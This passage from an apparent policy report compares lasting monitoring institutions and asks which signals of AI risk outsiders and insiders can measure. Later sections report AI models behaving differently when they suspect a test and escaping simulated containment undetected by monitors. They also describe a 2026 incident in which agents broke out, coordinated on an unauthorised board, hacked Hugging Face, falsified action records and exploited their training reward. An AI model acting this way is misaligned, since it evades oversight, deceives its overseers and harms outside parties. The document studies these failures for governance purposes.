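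Mahley also argued that the visits could expose trade secrets, such as a factory's capacity or the layout of its equipment. The protocol let companies withhold sensitive information, but a company that did so might look guilty. The United States had the most extensive biological defence programme of any country at the talks. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, attributes the rejection partly to American unwillingness to open some activities to international scrutiny.

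The Arms Control Association, an American group that supports such treaties, replied that critics were holding the protocol to a standard it was never meant to meet. In American usage, a ban is verifiable only if others can detect a violation with high confidence before it becomes a military threat. The protocol's more modest aim was to make violations riskier. It would also have allowed investigations of particular suspicions, which the calculation about random visits leaves out. But the modest benefit made the protocol's burdens harder to accept, especially for a country that expected most visits to be in countries unlikely to be making weapons.

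The protocol might have failed even with American support. Ward (2004) notes in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks required consensus and that several participants wanted to weaken the Convention. Russia, which Western governments suspected of still running a weapons programme, wanted to set quantities of germs that any facility could hold without suspicion. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted an international panel that could overrule national export limits.

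However, Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country at the final session that did not support the protocol. They also quote Elisa Harris, who had coordinated the Clinton administration's policy on biological weapons, as saying that the administration would have "embraced" the agreement. Ward's prediction may still be right, because accepting a text as the basis for a deal is easier than agreeing to every clause. But the other countries never had to show whether they would compromise.

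The question is still open 25 years later. Russian procedural objections cut the members' annual meeting in December 2025 to one day, with no substantive debate, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The United States used the occasion to discuss a proposal on AI and verification, but many details were unresolved.

NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists compliance and verification as one of seven subjects in the current talks. In August 2026 negotiators were still discussing what a proposed working group on verification would cover and whether any measures could be legally binding (CBW Events, 2026). Their last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference follows in 2027.

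### A likelier catastrophe with less money

The volcano researchers Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani argued in *Nature* in 2022 that the world does not watch volcanoes closely. If they are right, secrecy and intrusive inspections are not the only obstacles to monitoring, because volcanoes have no trade secrets and no government gains much by concealing one.

They focused on eruptions of magnitude 7, which ice cores suggest happen about once every 625 years, giving roughly a one in six chance of at least one in the next century. The last, at Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, killed an estimated 100,000 people locally and cooled the planet by about a degree. The crop failures that followed led to famine and epidemics. The University of Cambridge, where Mani works, says such an eruption would have a climate effect comparable to that of a 1 km wide asteroid hitting Earth, but is hundreds of times more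 likely than asteroid and comet impacts combined.

Planetary defence receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but no coordinated global programme prepares for large eruptions. Only 27 per cent of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby, and the global database of volcanic unrest includes records from about a third of those, or about 9 per cent of all eruptions in that period. Volcanologists have been asking for a dedicated monitoring satellite for more than twenty years.

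A better system could be worth paying for under the formula for the value of monitoring. A loss of $1 trillion once every 625 years averages $1.6 billion a year. If a system always gave warning and the warning prevented only 5 per cent of the loss, the system would be worth $80 million a year, nearly twice what NASA spends on asteroid observations.

The contrast in funding is less stark than it first looks, because most of the asteroid money goes to building spacecraft. ScienceAlert put the cost of DART alone at about $330 million. Astronomers have found more than nine tenths of the asteroids over 1 km wide, so part of the difference in risk comes from the search itself. They can follow a known orbit for decades with occasional observations, but monitoring a volcano requires instruments on or near it for as long as it might erupt.

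Predicting an eruption's size may also be harder than predicting an asteroid's path. According to Cassidy, nobody has monitored a volcano through an eruption of magnitude 7 or more, and the triggers of past ones seem to have varied. *People need to think bigger about volcanic catastrophes* (Gammon, 2022) quotes the volcanologist Einat Lev, who thinks that eruptions seem to come out of the blue because scientists lack the right data, and who wants forecasts as good as those for hurricanes. This is a good argument for more instruments, but they might not distinguish the start of a magnitude 7 eruption from that of a smaller one.

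Volcano monitoring does exist on a smaller scale. Many countries run observatories, which share information through a worldwide network, and nine centres warn airlines about volcanic ash. But the World Meteorological Organization reports in *Advancing Early Warnings for Volcanic Hazards* that equipment is fragile in many poorer countries and that responsibility for monitoring may be unclear. Cassidy and Mani have since founded a charity to reduce volcanic risk.

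### Testing seven explanations

SARS is the strongest evidence for the idea that lasting monitoring begins with a disaster, because it hastened the new Health Regulations. Asteroid and influenza monitoring are counterexamples. The asteroid budget began to rise before the explosion over Chelyabinsk, and the failure of a vaccine led to the influenza network.

Disasters have not always led to monitoring. In autumn 2001, shortly after talks on a biological weapons protocol collapsed, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The Arms Control Association reports that at a conference that winter, the American delegation still opposed the protocol and was alone in wanting to end the negotiating group's mandate. The January 2022 eruption in Tonga, the largest that instruments had ever recorded, led to no global monitoring programme.

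A clear physical signal seems more important. Nuclear tests and biological weapons both support this explanation. A large underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries whether or not the government responsible cooperates, while a secret biological weapons laboratory usually gives off no signal unless something escapes. When anthrax broke out near a Soviet weapons facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the government blamed tainted meat. According to Ward, Russia later opposed giving inspectors the power to investigate suspicious outbreaks. Disease surveillance is the exception, because it has lasted even though its signals can be unclear, as when doctors mistake Ebola for malaria. A signal is also not sufficient, since volcanoes produce tremors, gas and swelling ground but do not always get lasting monitoring.

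In all three lasting systems, scientists wanted the data for their own research. Nuclear monitoring is the best example, because its records helped research on plate tectonics. Visits to vaccine factories would have taught biologists very little. But demand from scientists was not enough to get volcanologists their satellite or to keep the PREDICT virologists' fieldwork going. Researchers can design and run a monitoring system, but they can seldom pay for it.

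NASA's asteroid programme best supports the theory that monitoring lasts when its host agency benefits, because the programme's budget grew while NASA was looking for asteroids that astronauts could visit. The CTBTO is a counterexample, since governments created it specifically for the test ban. That may be an advantage, because its monitoring does not have to compete with a host agency's other projects. The WHO had an interest in outbreaks but still halved its budget for them before the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. A host's interest therefore seems to explain a programme's growth better than its survival.

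The evidence that a legal duty helps monitoring last comes mainly from Lewis, who found that agencies created by statute survived longer. The way NASA's auditors used the 2005 asteroid law also suggests this. The two weapons treaties don't fit the pattern. The ban on biological weapons is in force but has no monitoring system, while the ban on nuclear tests has a worldwide monitoring network but is not in force. A law may protect monitoring that already exists, but a ban does not ensure that anyone will monitor for violations.

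One explanation is that monitoring lasts when it places little burden on powerful interests. This fits asteroids, since telescopes threaten nobody's business, and the biological weapons protocol, which companies and defence laboratories had reasons to resist. Chemical weapons are the main difficulty for this explanation, because inspectors have visited commercial chemical plants for decades, although SIPRI reports that a budget shortfall reduced the number of inspections in 2001. Industry evidently tolerates inspections, at least where the number of plants is limited and a visit can resolve a question. Still, the parts of a system that impose burdens tend to be the weakest. Governments delay reporting outbreaks that could hurt trade, and members of the test ban still can't demand inspections.

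Influenza shows why a possible response matters, because manufacturers can change the vaccine as soon as they know which strains are spreading. But monitoring can evidently survive without an effective response. NASA searched for asteroids for more than two decades before it tried to deflect one, and North Korea carried out six nuclear tests even though the network detected them all. Nobody can stop a large volcanic eruption, but governments could evacuate people and store food. Mani points out that deflecting an asteroid once seemed inconceivable, as stopping an eruption does now.

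### Surviving and working

An organisation can keep its office and budget without achieving much. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) classified 70 international organisations for economic cooperation between 1948 and 2013 as dead, "zombie" or alive. An organisation was dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* left it out or called it inactive. It was a zombie if it was still somewhat active but its members traded less with one another than a statistical model predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them and a few other factors. The rest were alive.

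By these definitions, about 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) covers a longer period and found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 had ceased to exist.

Trade is a rough test of whether an organisation works, because many other things affect trade. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little in freeing trade but became an important peacekeeping body. Gray attributes the difference between living organisations and zombies mainly to whether an organisation can recruit good staff and let them act without political interference. The Caribbean organisation CARICOM, for example, is based in Georgetown, Guyana, and had trouble filling its senior posts as crime rose and the country fell behind its neighbours.

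A monitoring institution that still exists but no longer does its job is especially hard to spot, because the catastrophe it watches for may not happen for decades. Everyday uses help by testing the system regularly. Earthquakes show whether CTBTO's stations are working, and a poorly matched influenza vaccine reveals a problem within a season. GPHIN had no such test, which helps explain why its international alerts lapsed with so little protest.

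A stalled body may still be worth keeping. Gray (2026) argues in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* that regular meetings can preserve legal authority and experience until political conditions improve. The Group of Scientific Experts did this for the test ban by continuing its seismic work between two rounds of talks. The annual meetings on biological weapons might one day serve the same purpose, but they have no working network to keep ready.

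### Which conditions look necessary?

A mandate, staff and a recurring budget can't explain permanence, because they are part of its definition. Four other conditions are present, at least roughly, in all three lasting systems:

- Outsiders can detect a useful signal without depending entirely on the people or governments they are monitoring.
- Somebody uses the data in ordinary years.
- Those with the power to stop the work find its costs acceptable.
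- Whoever pays gets something in return besides protection from a rare catastrophe.

The biological protocol did badly on all four conditions, at least from the American point of view. Volcano monitoring meets the first three reasonably well. Its main weakness seems to be the lack of a payer, because many of the instruments are needed in poorer countries, while the whole world would benefit from warning of a very large eruption. A disaster, a statute, an ambitious host agency and a proven response all help to start, enlarge or protect monitoring, but none seems indispensable.

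These conclusions are tentative, because testing seven conditions on three successes makes coincidences likely. Suppose that none of the seven is related to survival and that each is present in half of all cases, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would appear in all three successes is 1 − (7/8)⁷, or about 61 per cent. If the same condition must also be absent from both failures, the chance falls to about 20 per cent, which is still high. Deciding whether a condition is present also takes judgement, particularly for disease surveillance, which combines several systems.

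The cases are not independent either, because the United States paid a large part of the cost of all three lasting systems and rejected the biological protocol. Much of the pattern may therefore reflect American interests. The United States has now left WHO and fallen behind on its payments to CTBTO. If both organisations keep monitoring for another decade without American money, that explanation will look much weaker.

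## What can outsiders measure about AI risk?

Seismic waves are a good signal of a large nuclear test, and the reasons why suggest four questions to ask about any signal of AI risk:

1. Can outsiders observe it without the developer's consent?
2. Is it continuous, or does somebody have to arrange each measurement?
3. Does it rise and fall with the danger?
4. Is it hard to game, meaning to change the reading without changing the danger?

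AI risk is hard for outsiders to measure for several reasons. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, run on private companies' computers, and a new one can make recent measurements obsolete. The dangers also differ, so a good measure of one may be useless for the others. A model might help someone break into a hospital's network or make a pathogen, or it might act against its operators' instructions. Finally, unlike an asteroid, a model can behave differently when it is being tested.

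### Counting chips

Developers train frontier models on huge numbers of specialised chips, which somebody has to make, ship, house and power. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite an estimate that the computing power, or compute, used to train top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year. They want governments to be able to halt large training runs, and one of them works for the campaign group PauseAI, but they have a practical reason for watching compute, which is that people can count it before a model exists.

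The most detailed public counts come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. It adds up different chips by converting them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Speed here means operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a format now common in AI work. In Epoch AI's example, Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100s. The conversion matters because chips keep improving. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the computing power they supplied doubled.

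Companies rarely publish exact AI chip sales. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes all its figures as estimates, often with significant uncertainty, and says that Nvidia has disclosed the most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that cumulative sales had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, and that these chips would draw more than 10 gigawatts.

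The growth rate of AI computing capacity depends on what one measures. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* counts the total available and finds growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures how much work the chips can do when they run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year in which ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures can all be right, but somebody who tracked only raw chip speed would have underestimated the growth in the capacity to run agents.

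Outsiders can also use trade records to detect some activity that the people involved would rather hide. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. That is small compared with worldwide purchases of tens of billions of dollars a quarter, but at an illustrative $30,000 a chip, it would buy 100,000 chips, enough for a serious AI project.

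### Watching the buildings

A large AI data centre is hard to conceal because it needs land, cooling equipment and as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff find these sites through news reports and satellite images, then study more images, building permits and company statements. From this evidence, they estimate power, compute and cost using statistical and engineering models. They count buildings as one data centre if they have the same operator or hardware owner and are close together, usually within about 10 km.

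Independent trackers sometimes disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* compares Epoch AI's results with those of SemiAnalysis, a company that sells its forecasts to businesses. Epoch AI ranked Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes. SemiAnalysis does not publish its model, and Epoch AI publishes its method but not the details of how to read the satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

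A rough calculation shows how much a power estimate can reveal. Fifteen million H100-equivalents drawing 10 gigawatts works out at about 0.7 kilowatts each, so a million of them need some 700 megawatts, before counting the rest of the servers. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest operating site in September 2026, had an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers. The time needed for a training run is:

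T = F ÷ (N × r × u)

F is the number of operations in the run, N the number of chips, r the peak speed of each chip and u the share of that speed the developer achieves. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Regulatory proposals often use 10²⁵ operations as a threshold, which a million H100-equivalents could reach in about three and a half hours if u is 40 per cent.

But 5,000 of the same chips could do it in 29 days. They would draw about 3.5 megawatts, little enough to go unnoticed in an ordinary commercial data centre. Satellites are therefore good at finding the sites where companies build the very largest models, but they cannot reliably rule out a smaller project elsewhere.

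### What a chip count leaves out

As training methods improve, compute becomes a less reliable measure of danger. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, then after two years the 10²⁵-operation run would need only a ninth as many operations, and the 5,000 chips could finish it in just over three days. A threshold fixed today would miss that run. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept this and propose lowering the threshold whenever a model matches an earlier model's performance with less compute. Their system of counting chips would then depend on tests of what models can do.

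Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect companies to use a few giant data centres as long as large runs are legal, but a government breaking a ban to scatter its hardware. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips. This is sensible if the tracking starts early. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, so inspectors would already have millions of chips to find.

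The hardest thing for outsiders to determine is what the chips in a data centre are doing. A data centre may train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and it looks the same from space. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could distinguish these uses by power consumption alone if the operator wanted to deceive them. They see more promise in restricting the flow of data between groups of chips. Each group could still send text to customers, but it could not exchange with other groups the much larger quantities of data that a shared training run requires. Someone would have to enter the building to install and check this restriction, so it would require consent.

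### From hardware to ability

Outsiders can measure the danger more directly by testing a model. Anyone can test an open-weight model, because its developer has published the numbers that make it work. They don't need the developer's approval, and the developer can't stop them. Epoch AI's researchers tested GLM 5.3 in an isolated environment. Software companies often publish a security fix before it reaches every user, and the model used such fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Bogaart and colleagues report that each attack cost about $1,000 and needed no human help, though the researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

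The leading American companies keep their best models closed. Outsiders can buy access to the released ones, usually with safeguards switched on, and compare their scores on standard sets of problems, called benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its basic idea is to estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, from a curve of this form:

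expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Because researchers run different models on overlapping sets of benchmarks, they can compare two models that have few benchmarks in common.

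On 9 November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead is roughly four months of progress. Epoch AI had just changed its statistics to show more clearly how certain each comparison is. For example, it estimates a 72 per cent chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 per cent chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

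A general index can hide the capability a risk monitor is looking for. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model came last among those compared on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test, but stood out in offensive cybersecurity. An average of the two results would make the model look unremarkable.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a more intuitive unit. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. The model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time. They find it by fitting a curve that can be written as:

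p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. A four-hour horizon does not mean people can safely leave the model alone for four hours.

METR estimates a model's horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 it found that the horizon of the best models was roughly an hour and had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a range from 6 to 98 hours because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. Adding such tasks is slow, since somebody has to spend days or weeks on each one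 to measure how long it takes a person. Real jobs also tend to have vaguer goals than test tasks, so the horizon probably overstates how much work a company can hand over to a model.

### Breaking into Zero Energy

Outsiders can measure a specific danger more directly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, built a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on it. The institute then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for models to find.

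*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the test.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, but even that rate would be enough for an attacker who can try again for $168.

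The test conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that testers had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions available to the public. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be a harder target. But safeguards can fail and thieves can steal a model, so testing without safeguards is the right way to measure what the model itself can do.

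Results from another evaluator, Irregular, look less dramatic. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the "Easy" challenges, 39 per cent of the "Hard" ones and none of the "Elite" ones in tests on real software and hardware. The model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored higher on Hard (17 per cent) than on Easy (14 per cent), so the labels evidently do not match what is difficult for an AI. Astra's failure to solve any Elite challenge may therefore be less reassuring than it sounds.

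Testing on a range like Zero Energy also depends on the developer's consent. The AI Security Institute could examine GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, with safeguards off, only because OpenAI cooperated. The testing is also not continuous, because, unlike a seismic station, it may have to stop when what it measures becomes too dangerous. After agents in one of its own cyber tests acted against real people, the institute paused its riskiest evaluations and could resume most of its work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

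### Tests that wear out

De Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles, lasted only slightly longer. The puzzles come without instructions, so test-takers have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored below 1 per cent. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent.

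That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3 per cent. The software around the model accounted for the gap of almost 30 points, so a monitor that recorded only the standard score would have underestimated what a determined user could get the model to do. On either setup, though, the score rose far above 1 per cent within eight months, and many public bodies take longer than that to approve a budget.

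The curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index shows why a test stops being useful near either end of its range. A small gain in capability changes the expected score, p, in proportion to p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 at 50 per cent and about 0.01 at 99 per cent, so the same gain moves the score about 25 times as much at 50 per cent as at 99. A test may also start out too hard to register any progress. ARC-AGI-3 scores were below 1 per cent in March and gave little indication of what would happen by November.

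Testers can partly get round this by recording time and cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the newer model's median cost was 61 per cent lower. Testers can also keep renewing the questions. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but 39 per cent on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Fresh questions also reduce the chance that the answers were in a model's training data. However, scores from different versions are no longer directly comparable unless testers run some models on both. Like flu vaccine strains, AI tests would need regular replacement, which would require permanent staff.

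### When a model suspects a test

Replacing test questions does not help if a model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. This matters less for tests of ability than for tests of behaviour. If a model breaks into a network during a test without cheating, that is good evidence that it has the ability. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model may not have tried. But a model that behaves well only when observed would also pass a test of whether it obeys its limits.

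AI models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AI Security Institute's findings, states that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of episodes in one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' awareness of evaluation rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

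A simple model shows how badly this could distort a result:

observed rate = s × b₁ + (1 − s) × b₀

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of test episodes. It never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it does not. Testers would observe misbehaviour in 0.4 per cent of episodes. If the model never suspected a test in ordinary use, it would misbehave 10 per cent of the time, which is 25 times the rate testers observed.

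The 96 per cent figure does not establish that anything like this is happening. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and if it raises the question equally often with real customers, it may behave the same way in both settings. Finding out requires comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test, and researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. For AI, the evidence from ordinary use is mostly in the developer's own records.

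Researchers have so far learned about a model's suspicions largely by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats written reasoning and recorded actions as the two main sources for automated monitors, which are often AI models themselves. Written reasoning is becoming less complete evidence because models can solve harder problems without it. When the institute gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write down intermediate steps, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes.

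Monitoring an AI's actions alone may not be enough to catch misbehaviour. With safeguards switched off, testers asked Claude Mythos 5.2 to escape from the institute's simulated closed environments. In the weakest of these, 45 per cent of its attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of them. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Monitoring still works best where misbehaviour is difficult, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some of the properties it relies on are weakening faster than they had expected.

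### Which signals resemble a seismic wave?

| Signal | Visible without consent? | Continuous? | Tracks danger? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Partly, from accounts and trade data | Roughly quarterly | Loosely | Fairly, apart from smuggling |
| Large data centres | Yes | Yes, with regular satellite images | Loosely | Yes, unless the hardware is scattered |
| Capability index and time horizon | For released models | With each new model | For general ability | Partly, as developers can train for known tests |
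| Cyber range, safeguards off | Only for open-weight models | No | Closely, for one danger | A success is, a failure is not |
| Tests of behaviour | For released models | No | Closely, if behaviour is natural | No, if the model recognises them |

Large data centres are the closest physical equivalent to the seismic signals used to detect nuclear tests, because their owners cannot hide them, just as a government cannot hide a big explosion. But a seismic wave comes from the forbidden act itself, while a data centre, like a tunnel at a test site, shows only where something could happen and roughly how large it could be. Chip counts similarly help show which companies and countries need closer attention.

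Results from open-weight models are more like the xenon that escapes from an underground nuclear test. They show what kind of thing someone has made, and anyone can collect them, but they arrive late because open models usually trail the best closed ones by some months. For an ability such as hacking, the results might still come in time to warn the public before the ability becomes cheap and widespread. They give no warning of what the first company to develop it might do, or of what its model might do by itself.

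A model's behaviour produces no equivalent of a seismic wave that people outside the company could measure. A closed model that ignores its instructions on its developer's own computers might not use noticeably more electricity or score differently on a public benchmark. Outsiders may learn of it only if the company tells them or the damage reaches somebody else's network.

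## What can be learned only from inside AI companies?

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion but did not know whose agents were responsible until OpenAI told it. By then OpenAI had nearly eight weeks of evidence that its agents were escaping the environments it had built to contain them.

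### Who knew what, and when

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the evaluation's automatic scoring worked. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

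| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to ExploitGym, but they let it continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and they shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
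| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face stopped the attack by itself and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, the two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

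Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. In its report, OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' communications in early July, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Such signals look clearer in hindsight than they were, but the company had the information and lacked a set route from warning to decision. Having such a route is one of the five tests of permanence.

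On 6 July, a day after staff found the damaged server, OpenAI told a software maker about a flaw the agents had discovered in its product. Security researchers have a long-standing custom of reporting flaws this way, but AI companies had no comparable custom for reporting that their agents had escaped, so Hugging Face got no prompt warning.

OpenAI also decided what to reveal first. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained its models' role and credited both companies' security teams with finding the activity. It did not mention the warnings of May and June, which became public in August.

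### Six days inside OpenAI

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. Nobody could have discovered any of this by studying satellite images or testing the models OpenAI sells.

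The original plan was a two-day visit. On its first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI then invited it back a third time and supplied a much larger set. If METR had stopped after the second visit, it would have seen little more than a fifth of the transcripts. To check the larger set, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the transcripts covered slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

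OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with METR. The questions left out the training runs in May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who thought the researchers had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's organisational failures. The researchers had also agreed not to investigate how training produced the behaviour. OpenAI covered this in its own report, which disclosed that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

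OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. One of the noted redactions covers part of how OpenAI trained and used the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. METR could not run that model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

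Even with full access, the investigators could not have read everything, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). METR therefore had AI agents analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught several of their mistakes and could not rule out that some of their analysis was deliberately misleading. A permanent inspector would face the same problem whenever many agents misbehaved.

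METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also acknowledges that its staff knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies are likely to work. METR expects these to take weeks or months.

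### A failed model or a careless company?

In September, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI addressed the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). In it, co-chair Yoshua Bengio lists three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three occurred together in a real system that summer. The panel concluded that stopping the agents this time does not guarantee that people can control more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

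Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure of the model. They argue that this presents misconduct as a technical mystery and neglects ordinary corporate liability. The timeline strongly supports their case, since people at OpenAI noticed warning signs three times before the attack. But the panel did call neglected cybersecurity the default interpretation. It was more concerned that the agents were willing to break instructions and hide their actions.

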